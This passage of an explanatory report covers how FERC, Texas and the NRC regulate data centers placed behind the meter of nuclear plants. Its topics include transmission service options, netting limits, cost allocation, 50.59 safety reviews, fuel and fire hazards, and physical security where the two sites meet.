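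The data center pays for regulation and black start based on its full demand, whichever service it chooses. Regulation means constantly making small adjustments to power plants' output to keep supply equal to demand. Black start means certain plants can restart the grid after a blackout. FERC reasoned, much as Exelon and AEP had argued about Susquehanna, that a data center needs both even if it never draws grid power.

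### A 500 MW data center at a 1,200 MW reactor

Suppose a data center with a steady demand of 500 MW connects behind the meter of a single 1,200 MW reactor. While the reactor runs, the remaining 700 MW goes to the grid. The table shows what the data center may draw from the grid when the reactor is down. The 200 MW firm reservation is an example.

| Service | Normal grid conditions | Grid emergency | Capacity PJM buys for it |
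|---|---|---|---|
| Network service | 500 MW | 500 MW, unless PJM has to cut firm customers | 500 MW |
| Interim non-firm | Up to 500 MW, depending on the existing grid | PJM may cut it to 0 | None |
| Firm contract demand, 200 MW | 200 MW | 200 MW, with the same priority as other firm customers | 200 MW |
| Firm 200 MW plus non-firm 300 MW | Up to 500 MW | PJM may cut it to 200 MW | 200 MW |
| Non-firm, 500 MW reserved | Up to 500 MW, if the lines have room | PJM may cut it to 0 | None |
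| Non-firm at 0 MW | 0 | 0 | None |

The data center has to meet any shortfall by running its own generators or shutting down computers. That is manageable during a planned refueling, the kind of outage FERC had in mind when it said a data center could reserve non-firm service in advance. But a reactor trip comes without warning, so a data center without a reservation has to stop drawing power at once and can then ask for an hourly supply. It could instead keep a reservation every month, but it would have to pay for it whether or not the reactor tripped.

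The choice of service also affects how large a disturbance the grid must absorb. If the reactor trips, the grid loses the 700 MW it was receiving. A data center on network service then starts to draw 500 MW, so the total change is 1,200 MW, the same as if the data center were elsewhere on the grid. With 200 MW of firm service the change is 900 MW, and with non-firm service at 0 MW it is 700 MW. If the equipment that should disconnect the data center fails, the change is 1,200 MW whichever service the data center bought.

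FERC therefore attached penalties to the new services. According to Wilson and colleagues, a data center that takes power it has not reserved will owe a penalty. If it twice fails to follow an order to reduce its demand, PJM will end its service agreement. PJM will suspend service for up to 120 days the first time required control or protection equipment malfunctions, and will end the agreement the second time. The failure at Susquehanna in November 2023 would presumably have counted as a first malfunction. A suspension could cost a data center far more than better relays, so owners have good reason to maintain the equipment, but the penalties apply only after the grid has had to absorb the extra load.

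### The limit on netting

PJM bases a network customer's transmission charges on its demand during the local grid's busiest hour. Since 2004 it has let some customers subtract the output of their own generators from that demand, a practice called netting. A factory that uses 60 MW and generates 20 MW in that hour pays for 40 MW. Under the same rule, a data center with a generator that can meet all its demand could avoid these charges entirely.

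PJM told FERC that it had designed the rule for much smaller sites, such as a warehouse with solar panels. The rule did not limit how much demand a customer could subtract. PJM still had to serve these customers if their generators failed, but it left the subtracted demand out of its plans for lines and power plants. FERC concluded that other customers would bear the cost and the risk.

FERC ordered PJM to propose a limit, and mentioned 10 MW and 20 MW as points of reference. PJM proposed 50 MW, measured by the size of the generators. In June 2026, according to Wilson and colleagues, FERC accepted 50 MW but applied the limit to the demand that customers can subtract, or net, at one electrical location. Existing users can keep the old terms until December 2028, and some with contracts that depend on netting can keep them until the contracts end.

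A 500 MW data center has to pay for network service on its full demand or accept limits on its use of the grid. FERC also corrected an inconsistency in its December order, which had offered the new services only to co-located customers. Customers with their own on-site generation may now buy those services too if they can limit what they draw from the grid, according to Troutman Energy Report.

### Upgrades before a plant withdraws capacity

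An existing plant that starts supplying a data center that is not on network service must give up the matching capacity interconnection rights, as Talen did at Susquehanna. In the example, the reactor would keep 700 MW of rights if the data center were on non-firm service.

FERC ruled that an existing plant may not begin this service until all the upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable for existing customers are in operation. The necessary meters and protective equipment must also be in place. The plant's owner pays the full cost. PJM said it already followed this practice, but its tariff did not require it.

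The rule reduces the time savings that made existing plants attractive to data centers. If PJM finds that a transmission line a hundred miles away is too weak, the data center has to wait for an upgrade.

States and consumer groups wanted a more thorough and open study. PJM uses a procedure it described as suited to changes with "relatively small MW impacts", and the parties negotiate the results under confidentiality agreements. Pennsylvania's utility commission complained that state regulators sometimes first hear of a project when PJM files it with FERC. They get earlier notice when a plant closes, although the effect on the grid can be the same. FERC kept the procedure but ordered PJM to describe in its tariff what the study covers and what information the owner must provide.

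These upgrades are to the grid, so the rule does not ensure that anyone builds a power plant to replace the lost supply. FERC found too little evidence in this case to change the capacity market. It also observed, as Talen's economists had, that new demand strains supply whether or not it is co-located. But the strain in PJM is severe. PJM expects to add 2,000 to 3,000 MW of supply a year while data centers add 5,000 to 7,000 MW of demand, according to figures cited by Wilson and colleagues.

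### Who should pay for the grid

Plant owners argued that utilities build lines for customers who may draw power at any time, so a data center that gives up that right should not pay as though PJM had to build for it. Constellation told FERC that connecting a 1,000 MW data center as a network customer would cost about $126 million, which PJM would spread across all transmission customers. It also cited a Duke University study that found PJM could serve nearly 18,000 MW of new demand without more capacity if the new customers cut their annual use by 0.5%, with the cuts made when the grid is most strained.

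Constellation also defended the equipment that disconnects a data center. A former head of transmission planning at PJM testified for the company that each part of the system has a backup. The data center would draw grid power unexpectedly only if the plant tripped and both sets of relays then failed. Planners do not normally design the grid to withstand three failures in a row.

The relay argument is sound if the two sets of relays fail independently. But a wrong setting or a maintenance mistake could disable both, and PJM had seen these systems fail. A single failure at a 500 MW site would probably be manageable, since the grid must already withstand the loss of a large reactor. PJM's concern about many such sites is harder to answer, because one widespread disturbance could require all their relays to work at once.

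The transmission utilities repeated Exelon and AEP's argument from the Susquehanna case that a data center connected to a grid-dependent plant depends on the grid too. They estimated that exempting a 480 MW data center near Chicago from network charges would save it $121 million a year and add about $26 to a typical household's annual bill. Like the $140 million estimate for Susquehanna, this estimate assumes the data center would otherwise have paid those charges in the same area.

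Consumer advocates and cooperatives also raised the question of who had taken the risk on nuclear power. Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative, which is owned by its customers, said the public had paid for many of these plants through regulated rates and had borne the risk of building them, so it was unfair to dedicate the plants' remaining years of operation to one private buyer. Constellation answered that customers had paid for electricity, had never owned the plants, and no longer bear the risk if a plant loses money. Constellation is right that customers never owned the plants, but that does not settle whether the grid charges are fair.

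FERC's compromise gives plant owners most of what they wanted on price. The charges for regulation and black start cost them little, and Constellation itself called such charges a "peripheral issue". More money depends on whether a data center that reserves 0 MW should contribute to the cost of the lines. FERC asked for arguments on an extra charge for relying on the grid, then postponed deciding until it has some experience with the new services. Commissioner Judy Chang supported the delay but warned that other customers might have to make up the difference, according to Troutman Energy Report. She said she was ready to act if that happened.

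### Federal and state authority

The case also raised the question of how far federal authority extends behind a plant's meter. Talen argued that a data center with no right to grid power takes no service that FERC regulates. It said that FERC's authority came only from the plant's own connection contract, and that a broader claim would put the whole electricity system under federal control. Two California utilities went further and said that FERC could not use the plant's connection to set terms for a retail customer.

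FERC answered that its authority over the plant's connection and the transmission service bought for the data center was enough to support the new rules. States still decide how to divide federally approved transmission charges among retail customers. They also still control retail sales, so FERC's rules do not make co-location legal throughout PJM. In Virginia, for example, a plant owner could sell directly to a data center only if state law authorized it to supply retail customers in that area, according to the Northern Virginia cooperative.

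PJM and PPL thought that some sales might escape regulation. They read Pennsylvania law to mean that a generator serving a single customer is not a public utility, so the state would not oversee the sale, and FERC does not regulate retail sales. Pennsylvania's commission rejected that reading. FERC agreed with the commission that there was no gap, because whichever body regulates a part of the grid can regulate the services a data center takes from it. This reasoning does not settle which rules govern a Pennsylvania plant owner's sale of the power itself. FERC suggested asking the state for a ruling.

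In the co-location case, FERC declined to settle how far its authority extends over the connection of very large customers to transmission lines, which states and utilities have traditionally handled. Vistra, which owns nuclear plants in PJM and Texas, and several environmental groups wanted FERC to regulate these connections. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, also asked FERC to consider standard procedures for them.

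### The wider case on large customers

On the same day as the June 2026 co-location order, FERC opened six cases on large loads, one for each regional grid operator it regulates. The PJM case is docket EL26-67. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that has a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, connects to the grid at more than 69,000 volts, and is not co-located with a power plant.

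FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's tariff is inadequate for these customers too. It gave PJM and the transmission utilities 60 days to defend the tariff or propose changes on four subjects:

- how large customers apply for service, what studies they need and how they must operate
- how much the grid upgrades cost, with a standard contract to keep other customers from paying if a project falls through
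- cheaper or faster service for customers that can limit their demand
- terms for power plants that serve a large customer on the same site or nearby

A customer counts as nearby if its effect on the grid is essentially the same as that of a customer at the plant's own substation. FERC gave the example of a data center no more than two substations away. Co-location could become less attractive if nearby data centers can get flexible service without connecting behind the plant's meter, because their owners would have less reason to deal with the plant's engineering and safety rules. The case is about transmission service, so FERC again relied on the part of its authority that is least in dispute. It also said it did not intend to disrupt existing deals.

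PJM's answer in this case and its revised co-location rules were both due on August 17, 2026. PJM also had to report within 30 days on how it would secure enough generation. It had forecast that peak demand would grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30,000 MW of that growth. PJM had proposed to start the new co-location services on June 1, 2029. According to Wilson and colleagues, FERC told PJM to justify that date and to consider offering the interim and non-firm services earlier. PJM cannot sell any of the new services until FERC accepts the final terms.

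### Texas

Because FERC has little authority over the main Texas grid, the state legislature could write its own co-location rules in Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. The law covers customers that need 75 MW or more. Before one can connect behind the meter of a plant that was already operating in September 2025, the plant's owner needs approval from the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), first studies the effect on the grid. The commission can then approve the project, refuse it or attach conditions. If it does not act within 180 days, the project is approved automatically.

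Texas's conditions can require a data center to reduce its demand in an emergency so that some of an existing plant's output can go to the public. This matters more to other customers than a penalty or a transmission charge. Under FERC's approach in PJM, emergency cuts instead apply to what a data center draws from the grid, and FERC noted that a data center on interim service might still be able to take power from the plant beside it.

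The law could apply to Comanche Peak, Vistra's two-reactor plant southwest of Fort Worth, which can produce about 2,400 MW. In 2025 Vistra announced a 20-year agreement to sell 1,200 MW from the plant to a large company it did not name. The project will need the state's approval if the buyer connects a data center behind the plant's meter. That review does not apply if the buyer takes the power through the grid, although the law has other requirements for large customers. In both cases, one state commission handles questions that FERC and 13 states must divide between them in PJM. The NRC and NERC have the same responsibilities in Texas as elsewhere.

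### Security questions outside these rules

The PJM rules deal with security only where it affects the electricity supply. FERC asked for proposals on backup relays, alarms and equipment that shows PJM how much power a data center is drawing. These measures help protect the grid from a data center that draws too much or disconnects unexpectedly.

PJM's rules do not set how close a data center may be to a reactor, or how much diesel fuel and how many batteries it may keep there. They do not cover the vetting of its workers and contractors, specify whose guards respond to an intruder on the boundary between the two sites, or require the data center's computer networks to be separate from the plant's. PJM did mention that the grid must supply nuclear plants with power for a safe shutdown, but as evidence that co-located data centers use the grid and should pay for it. Whether a fault at the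 data center could interrupt that supply is a nuclear safety question, which the plant's owner has to examine under NRC rules.

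## What nuclear safety review asks about a data center next door

The NRC licenses reactors, not data centers, so it cannot order Amazon to move a fuel tank. It can, however, require the plant's owner to show that the reactor is safe with the tank where it is. The NRC therefore controls a co-located project indirectly, by regulating changes to the plant and its site, such as a new line at the switchyard or a new industrial facility nearby. In most cases, the owner first applies a test in a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, to decide whether a change needs the NRC's approval.

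### The 50.59 evaluation

Every US commercial reactor has a final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations behind its safety limits. The owner has to keep this report up to date. In a 50.59 evaluation, engineers compare a proposed change with it. Remer, Boardman and colleagues (2022), in *Report on the Creation and Progress of the Hydrogen Regulatory Research*, explained the test in a study of hydrogen production at nuclear plants. It works like this:

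1. The owner checks whether the change would alter the plant's technical specifications, which are operating limits in its license. If so, the owner must ask the NRC for a license amendment.
2. If not, the owner checks whether the change affects equipment or procedures described in the safety report. If it doesn't, the test ends there.
3. If it does, the owner answers eight questions about the change.
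4. If every answer is no, the owner may go ahead without asking the NRC. A single yes means that the owner must get an amendment, redesign the project or drop it.

The table puts the eight questions in plain words, with hypothetical examples of how a data center could lead to a yes.

| Would the change... | Example |
|---|---|
| make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent? | Faults on the new line cause more losses of offsite power |
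| make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely? | Distorted current from the data center overheats the motors of safety pumps |
| more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an accident? | The owner moves the exclusion-area boundary closer to the reactor to make room for buildings |
| more than minimally increase the radiation dose from an equipment malfunction? | The owner alters the control room's ventilation to keep out generator exhaust, and it now protects operators less well if a filter fails |
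| make a new type of accident possible? | Fuel stored next door could explode |
| make a malfunction possible that has a different result from those in the report? | One relay failure could disconnect both offsite power circuits, when the report assumed that only one could fail |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | A larger loss of load pushes the pressure in the reactor's cooling system above its limit |
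| depart from a calculation method in the safety report? | Engineers replace the report's method for working out how much smoke would reach the control room |

Good design could avoid most of these problems. The rule gives no number for "minimal", so the owner's engineers have some room for judgment. The test determines only whether the NRC must approve a change first, so answering no to all eight questions doesn't prove that the change is safe. The owner is responsible for safety either way. It keeps a record of each evaluation that NRC inspectors can examine, and sends the NRC brief summaries at least every two years.

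An amendment is slower and more public. When Constellation asked for amendments to restart the Crane plant, the NRC published a notice on February 24, 2026. The public had until March 26 to comment and until April 27 to request a hearing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments* (2026). In the notice, *Crane Clean Energy Center; Applications for Amendments to Renewed Facility License*, the NRC proposed to find that the changes involved no significant hazards. That finding allows it to issue an amendment before a hearing is over. Some owners can also ask for a faster review if they show that a change has little effect on the plant's overall risk.

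The 50.59 test doesn't cover everything. *NRC Staff Perspectives on Hydrogen Production at Nuclear Power Plants*, a presentation by NRC staff (Lewin, 2025), lists several subjects that have their own rules. Each plant's license has conditions on fire protection. A change to the site requires a review against the emergency plan even if the plan itself stays the same, and the owner needs approval for any revision that makes the plan less effective. Spent fuel in storage casks has a separate version of the 50.59 test because a cask's design may differ from the design of the reactor's safety equipment. Changes to the security plan also have their own rule.

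### A new high-voltage line

A behind-the-meter connection changes the electrical system that carries the plant's output and, in many layouts, its offsite power. Klein (2025), in *Considerations for Behind-the-Meter Large Electrical Loads*, listed the studies that EPRI thinks such a connection needs. In EPRI's example, the data center's line joins on the high-voltage side of the plant's step-up transformer, before the meter. The main studies are these:

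- Stability: whether the generator stays in step with the grid after a fault or a sudden change in demand. If it doesn't, protective equipment disconnects it.
- Short circuit: how much current would flow into a fault. New equipment can increase that current, and every circuit breaker must be able to interrupt it.
- Harmonics: how much the data center distorts the smooth wave of alternating current. Its power supplies can draw current unevenly, which heats motors and transformers and can cause relays to misread conditions.
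- Protection: whether the relay nearest a fault acts first. If the settings are wrong, a fault in the data center's substation could disconnect the generator.
- Offsite power: whether the grid can still supply the plant's own equipment at the right voltage, through circuits that don't fail together.

The protection study may require new relays as well as new settings. Many relays compare the current entering a section of equipment with the current leaving it, because a difference normally means a fault. If engineers add a branch to the data center within that section, several hundred megawatts leave at a point the relays don't measure. Without a redesign, the relays would treat normal supply to the data center as a fault and trip the plant.

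Offsite power matters most just after a reactor trip. If the data center stays connected and starts drawing from the grid, it can lower the voltage in the switchyard while the plant's pumps need power from there. The breaker that PJM wanted at Susquehanna to protect the grid can therefore affect the reactor too, and the plant's engineers have to consider what happens if it fails to open.

EPRI's list also includes the sudden loss of the data center's demand, and it covers plants with one generator separately from plants with two or more. The 50.59 assessment draws on all of these results. An owner may well be able to answer no to every question if the new line is separate from the offsite circuits and has reliable relays. A layout in which one failed breaker could disconnect both circuits would probably need the NRC's approval, though most owners would rather change the layout.

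### The exclusion area

NRC rules set the size of the exclusion area by the radiation dose a person could receive at its edge. Under the older siting rules, which apply to most plants now running, a person standing on the boundary for the first two hours of an assumed severe release must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, several times the yearly limit for a nuclear worker. People inside the boundary could receive more, so the operator needs authority over them.

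EPRI notes that a data center could legally stand partly or wholly inside the exclusion area, but advises against it. The nuclear operator would have some control over the data center's operations and might have to order the data center's staff to leave during an emergency. This would suit neither company, because a cloud-computing business promises its customers uninterrupted service and restricts building access to protect their data, and a nuclear operator cannot let a tenant's contract delay an evacuation.

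A data center outside the exclusion area is still part of emergency planning. For large reactors, authorities plan for evacuation and sheltering in a zone that extends about 10 miles from the plant. A data center close enough for a behind-the-meter line to one of today's large plants will almost always be inside that zone. EPRI doesn't regard this as much of a problem, but emergency planners have to account for the data center's staff, and for construction crews that may be much larger, using the same roads as the plant's other neighbors.

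### Fuel, fumes and fire

Plant owners also have to consider what could go wrong at nearby sites. EPRI's usual practice when choosing a site for a new reactor is to identify hazardous facilities within five miles, such as factories, railroads and gas pipelines. An owner can use a shorter distance if it shows that an accident at the facility would not endanger the plant.

A data center's backup power equipment is more hazardous than its computers. EPRI points to stored fuel, gas lines and hydrogen fuel cells. A nuclear plant's emergency generators supply only its safety equipment, which needs a small percentage of the plant's output. A data center typically has enough generators to meet its whole normal demand, so a large one can store far more diesel than the nuclear plant beside it.

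Diesel is harder to ignite than gasoline or hydrogen, so an explosion is probably less of a concern than a fire or smoke. EPRI warns that exhaust from generators running for a long time, or a large fire at the data center, could make the air in the reactor's control room unsafe to breathe. Operators have to stay in that room during an accident. Whether enough exhaust would reach them depends on local wind patterns, the distance and the control room's ventilation, so the owner needs a site-specific calculation.

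The contract for grid power can affect this calculation. A data center on one of PJM's interruptible services may have to run its own generators whenever the reactor stops and the grid is short of power. An analysis that assumed only monthly tests and occasional brief outages would underestimate the exhaust from several days of continuous running. Air-pollution permits may limit how long the generators can run, but EPRI mentions those limits mainly for non-emergency use.

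Construction can also be a hazard. Developers often build data centers in phases over several years, and EPRI advises the owner to assess the later phases at the start. Otherwise the owner has to evaluate each phase before work on it begins, which can delay the project. Assessing the phases together also makes it easier to see the combined effect of all the fuel and buildings.

Eachus (2025), a resident near Susquehanna, raised this question of combined effects in *CAC Testimony*, given to an advisory council to Pennsylvania's environmental department. He said that Amazon's campus had 204 aboveground diesel tanks holding 1.3 million gallons, with a gas pipeline and hydrogen storage nearby, and that no state or federal agency had studied the dangers together. His figures have no independent confirmation, but the amount of diesel is plausible, since at a typical 14 kilowatt-hours per gallon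 it would run a 480 MW data center for about 38 hours.

Dividing the fuel among many tanks should limit the size of a single fire, if it cannot spread between tanks. The tanks would average about 6,400 gallons each. Eachus also reported a hydrogen explosion on October 28, 2025, but gave no details that tie it to the data center. Nuclear plants themselves store hydrogen, partly for use in their generators.

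In his testimony, he also quoted the environmental department's reply that its tank permit was "not designed, nor intended, to consider fire and explosion concerns". It left those concerns to the state's Department of Labor and Industry, whose rules cover flammable and combustible liquids. The plant's owner and the NRC are responsible for considering how a fire would affect a reactor, so no state permit for the tanks can show that the owner has done so.

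### Hydrogen production as a precedent

The closest worked example of a large industrial customer beside a US reactor is a plant that makes hydrogen by splitting water. Idaho National Laboratory researchers worked with an engineering firm and nuclear industry licensing experts to see whether reactor owners could add one without a license amendment. Remer and colleagues reported the result, a generic 50.59 evaluation of a 100 MW hydrogen plant connected to a hypothetical 1,200 MW reactor. The hydrogen plant would take electricity, as well as heat from the reactor's steam.

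The group answered no to all eight questions. For the electrical connection, it reasoned that relays would keep a fault on the new equipment from reaching the offsite supply, and that equipment built to the usual codes would very rarely trip the generator. Changes in the hydrogen plant's demand would cause only small disturbances, which the existing controls could handle.

To assess explosions, researchers modeled a complete pipe rupture and assumed that the hydrogen detonated. They first placed the hydrogen plant 1 kilometer from the reactor's important equipment, then found that 500 meters would be enough. At that distance, the pressure from the worst credible blast would fall below 1 pound per square inch, low enough to leave safety equipment working. A blast was most likely to affect the reactor by damaging the switchyard, which could cut off offsite power. The researchers estimated that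 a 100 MW hydrogen plant would make a loss of offsite power 0.2% more frequent, and a 1,150 MW plant 1.3% more frequent. The new steam pipes had a larger effect, making a break in a main steam line 5.6% more frequent, though the researchers still considered that increase minimal.

In the blast analysis, the worst explosion came from one hydrogen module, so adding modules made an explosion more likely but no larger. The same should hold for a data center's diesel tanks if their owner spaces and separates them properly.

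Remer and colleagues called their evaluation "indicative, not determinative". Plants have different licenses, and some have unusual conditions that could require an amendment even if the design raises no safety problem. A plant without 500 meters to spare would need its own analysis. The group had not done the formal explosion evaluation described in NRC guidance. It expected a hydrogen plant to pass, and several of its eight answers depend on that expectation.

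The electrical findings are harder to apply to a data center. The hydrogen plant would use about 8% of the reactor's electrical output, while a 480 MW data center supplied by one Susquehanna unit would use 38%. The group planned to study a 500 MW hydrogen plant next and thought the larger size might show where an owner would need an amendment. It had not yet reached a conclusion about a customer as large as Amazon's proposed data center.

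Another difference is who controls the demand. The group assumed that the nuclear plant's operators would control the connection to the hydrogen plant, so the hydrogen plant could not change the reactor's power without their knowledge. Amazon controls its own computers, and their demand can change with their workload. A nuclear plant's owner could limit those changes by contract or with equipment, but would have to show in its evaluation that the limits work.

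Lewin, speaking for the NRC's staff, took a similar view of hydrogen. He said that the existing rules "adequately" support hydrogen production and that whether a plant needs an amendment depends on its license. He added that a company can ask the NRC to review a general design in advance, and plant owners can then rely on that review in their own amendment requests. This option might help a data-center developer planning the same connection at several plants. But the staff's conclusion was about hydrogen, on which the NRC had published a technical report in June 2024. There is no known NRC report of that kind on large data centers.

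### The NRC's record on data centers

Talen's best-known NRC filing about Susquehanna from the campus's early years was the plant's environmental report for 2021, submitted in 2022. EPRI cites it as an example of the environmental issues that a behind-the-meter connection can raise. It was a routine report on matters other than radiation, which Talen has to file every year. Talen Energy's *2023 Annual Environmental Operating Report (Nonradiological)*, a later report in the series, contains no new regulatory commitments. The 2022 filing was therefore not a request to approve the data center, and an annual report of this kind does not replace a reactor safety evaluation.

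There is no known license amendment for the connection either. Talen presumably decided it did not need one, but no 50.59 evaluation of the data center appears to be public. The NRC may have inspected the work without attracting attention, since inspectors can examine such changes during routine oversight.

There have been few formal disputes. In late 2022, the NRC (2022) was considering whether to approve a transfer of control over Susquehanna's licenses resulting from Talen's bankruptcy reorganization. The objection in a hearing request posted by Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), a Pennsylvania watchdog group, was that Talen's recovery depended on a risky business next to the plant. Talen had stopped building a bitcoin mine there during the bankruptcy. The objection concerned Talen's finances more than fires or electrical faults, and there is no known ruling on it.

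Members of the public can also petition the NRC at any time to take enforcement action against a plant. In July 2025, NRC's *2.206 Petition Documents* listed two petitions under consideration, one about the company Holtec and one about the Diablo Canyon plant in California. On May 27, 2026, the agency released *2.206 Petition Regarding Potential Explosive Hazards nearby the Susquehanna Steam Electric Station* (2026). The title suggests a concern like the one Eachus had raised six months earlier, but it doesn't mention a data center. There is no known connection between the petition and Eachus's concern, and no known decision on the petition.

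There is also little general guidance. In 2024, Congress told the NRC to report on licensing issues when new types of reactors share a site with industrial plants or other facilities. NRC's *Licensing Considerations Relating to Use of Nuclear Energy for Nonelectric Applications* (2025), sent to Congress in May 2025, mainly covers reactors that supply heat or make products such as hydrogen, whereas a data center usually needs only electricity. In April 2026, Idaho National Laboratory produced a draft guide, INL's *Nuclear Power for Data Centers Playbook* (2026), but it does not bind plant owners as an NRC rule does.

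The NRC is revising many of its rules under a May 2025 order from President Trump. In July 2026 it proposed a package of 17 sets of changes, including some to emergency planning and reactor siting, according to Power Magazine. The new siting criteria would be more flexible to suit a wider range of reactors, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. The criteria that the NRC wants to loosen apply to applications made after January 1997, so this change matters more for new reactors beside data centers than for plants like Susquehanna. The order set a November 2026 deadline for the final rules, according to NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*.

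### Whether the owner should judge its own change

The nuclear industry defends the existing rules on the grounds that owners make many changes to their plants and know them better than anyone else. If the NRC had to approve every new line or relay in advance, its staff would have less time for the changes that matter most. The hydrogen group said it wanted to spare owners "the uncertainty of the LAR process" (license amendment requests). It saw that uncertainty as an obstacle to investment. Its members therefore had a reason to favor 50.59, although they also published their reasoning and the gaps in it.

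Critics object to how little the public can see. Eric Epstein, a longtime critic of the nuclear industry in Pennsylvania, asked in *AI and Nuclear Power on the Susquehanna River* (2025) when, if ever, the public would have a chance to take part. Under 50.59, it may never get one. The owner makes the decision privately, and neighbors may learn of it from a short summary after construction has finished. In August 2026, Illinois asked the NRC to keep its independent oversight, inspection and verification, in comments on the agency's wider revision of its rules (State attorneys general, 2026).

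The owner's financial interest strengthens this objection. Talen was selling power to the same company whose fuel and equipment it had to assess, and a finding that the project needed an amendment could have delayed the sale. But an owner would also lose a lot of money if a poor connection kept tripping its reactor, so it has good reason to get the electrical studies right. That incentive is weaker for rare events, such as a large fire during a reactor accident, because an owner could neglect them for decades without losing any money.

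An amendment would not guarantee a hearing. In June 2026, an NRC licensing board refused Epstein's request for one on Crane's restart. It accepted that he had the right to take part but ruled that the issue he raised did not meet the requirements for a hearing. Even so, the public could read the application and the NRC's notice before the agency decided. Although 50.59 doesn't require it, a plant owner could offer some of that openness by publishing its 50.59 evaluation before construction, with the security details removed.

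## Physical security where two guarded sites meet

A nuclear plant's owner could publish most of a safety evaluation, but it has to keep its security plan secret. Outsiders can therefore read what the NRC requires of every plant, but not how a particular plant complies. The public rules make the owner responsible for knowing who and what comes near the reactor. A data center would complicate that by bringing in many people who work for someone else, along with their vehicles.

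### What the NRC requires

The main rule is 10 CFR 73.55, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*. It requires the owner to protect the plant against radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could endanger the public by releasing radiation. The plant has to withstand only the attackers described in the NRC's "design basis threat". The NRC keeps the details confidential, but the public text mentions vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The owner must be able to detect and stop such a threat at all times, before it causes significant damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel.

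Controls get stricter closer to the reactor. In the owner-controlled area, the outermost security zone, the owner puts up barriers where its analysis shows they are needed. Inside that is the protected area, which only people, vehicles and materials needed for official duties there may enter. Guards confirm each person's identity and authorization and carry out searches. Vital equipment is in locked areas further inside, normally behind at least two barriers.

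Anyone who enters the protected area without an escort needs clearance under another rule, 10 CFR 73.56. The owner checks the person's criminal and credit history, arranges a psychological assessment and has supervisors watch for worrying behavior afterwards. Plant owners share this information, so they can find out whether an applicant has been barred from another plant. The owner also needs a program against insider threats, which combines these checks with drug testing, computer security and physical protection.

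Much of the security at nuclear plants dates from the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The NRC first issued orders to plant owners, who added guards, patrols and barriers and investigated their workers more thoroughly. It then turned the orders into general rules. It proposed these in 2006, held three public meetings on them and accepted comments for five months. When it issued the final rules, the NRC (2009) noted that it had not significantly revised its reactor security requirements for nearly 30 years.

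### What each company is protecting

Nuclear security is meant to prevent the theft of nuclear material as well as sabotage. Theft is a smaller concern at today's power plants because their fresh fuel would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, and their spent fuel is heavy and dangerously radioactive. Some new reactor designs use more highly enriched fuel, which needs better protection against theft.

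A data center's owner mainly wants to keep its service running and protect information, which may include customers' records or the trained parameters of an AI model. A thief could copy this information over a network without going near the building. Guards and locks still matter, since an intruder could steal storage drives or damage equipment. But no federal agency oversees a commercial data center's guard force the way the NRC oversees a nuclear plant's. The company, its customers and its insurers mostly set the standards.

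The two companies can also tolerate different kinds of failure. A cloud-computing company can keep copies of its data elsewhere and move some of its work to another site. If it suspects an intruder, it may prefer to shut down part of a building. A nuclear plant's owner can shut down the reactor, but the fuel still needs cooling, so operators and guards have to stay.

Each company also has reasons to keep the other out. Amazon would not want a plant's guards walking through its server rooms, and the plant's owner can't let Amazon's visitors approach the reactor. But the owner needs to know about nearby activity that could affect the plant, including some that a cloud-computing company would normally keep confidential.

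### Sharing a boundary or only adjoining one

In practice, 73.55 rules out a data center inside the protected area, because vehicles there may be used only for plant functions or emergencies, not for delivering servers. The rule also normally requires a clear outdoor strip along the protected area's barrier so that guards can see activity on both sides. A data center could be closer to the plant's outer boundary, or even inside the owner-controlled area, if the owner could account for it in the plant's security program.

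No US data center is known to share a security perimeter with an operating reactor. The clearest case of a campus next to one is Susquehanna, where Amazon's buildings are beside the plant. Talen sold that campus to Amazon in 2024, which suggests that each company controls its own site. However, Talen could have kept some rights over the land, and the precise security boundary is not public. The contracts for Crane, Clinton, Vogtle and Hatch are for power delivered over the grid, so they don't raise the question of a shared perimeter.

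The reasons EPRI gives for keeping a data center out of the exclusion area also support leaving empty land between the two sites and giving each its own entrances, staff and services. With a buffer, a lost delivery driver is less likely to reach the plant's fence, and guards have more time to find out what a stranger wants. The electrical connection seldom rules out a buffer, because a behind-the-meter line can run for several miles.

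### Crews, deliveries and visitors

Construction is probably the most difficult period, because contractors come and go. The NRC doesn't vet those who stay on the data center's land, so they need only the checks that the developer and its contractors choose to make.

Some data center workers may also have work to do at the plant, such as connecting the new power line. An electrician can't work unescorted in the protected area without clearance under 10 CFR 73.56, even if the cloud-computing company has carefully checked that person. An escort is reasonable for a short job but occupies someone at the plant. For a large crew, the owner would do better to start the clearances early or move the work outside the protected area.

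People who never enter the plant may also need clearance. In 2009 the NRC extended its access rules to people who could use electronic systems to harm a plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. If a data center's engineers could operate a shared breaker from their own control room, the plant's owner would have to consider whether they needed nuclear clearance. Letting only plant staff operate the breaker would avoid the problem.

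Deliveries and visitors are easier to separate. If the data center has its own entrance road, the plant's guards don't have to deal with its trucks carrying servers, diesel and building materials, or with its customers on tours.

The plant's guards generally have no special power over the data center's workers or visitors beyond the plant's property line, or beyond the edge of the exclusion area if that is farther out. They can ask the data center's guards for help or call the police. The data center's guards likewise have no authority at the plant.

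The two companies therefore need a written agreement on who responds to someone at the boundary, who calls the police, and how each warns the other about drills, alarms and unusual deliveries. The NRC can require the plant's owner to have a workable security plan, but it can't order a cloud-computing company to sign one of these agreements. The owner has the most bargaining power before it sells the land or the electricity, so it should settle these terms then.

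### When an emergency affects both sites

In a serious accident, the staff of a data center inside the plant's emergency planning zone might have to leave or stay indoors. The computers could run for a while with few people on site, but they would eventually need repairs, and the backup generators might need more diesel. Roadblocks could stop the repair crews and fuel trucks.

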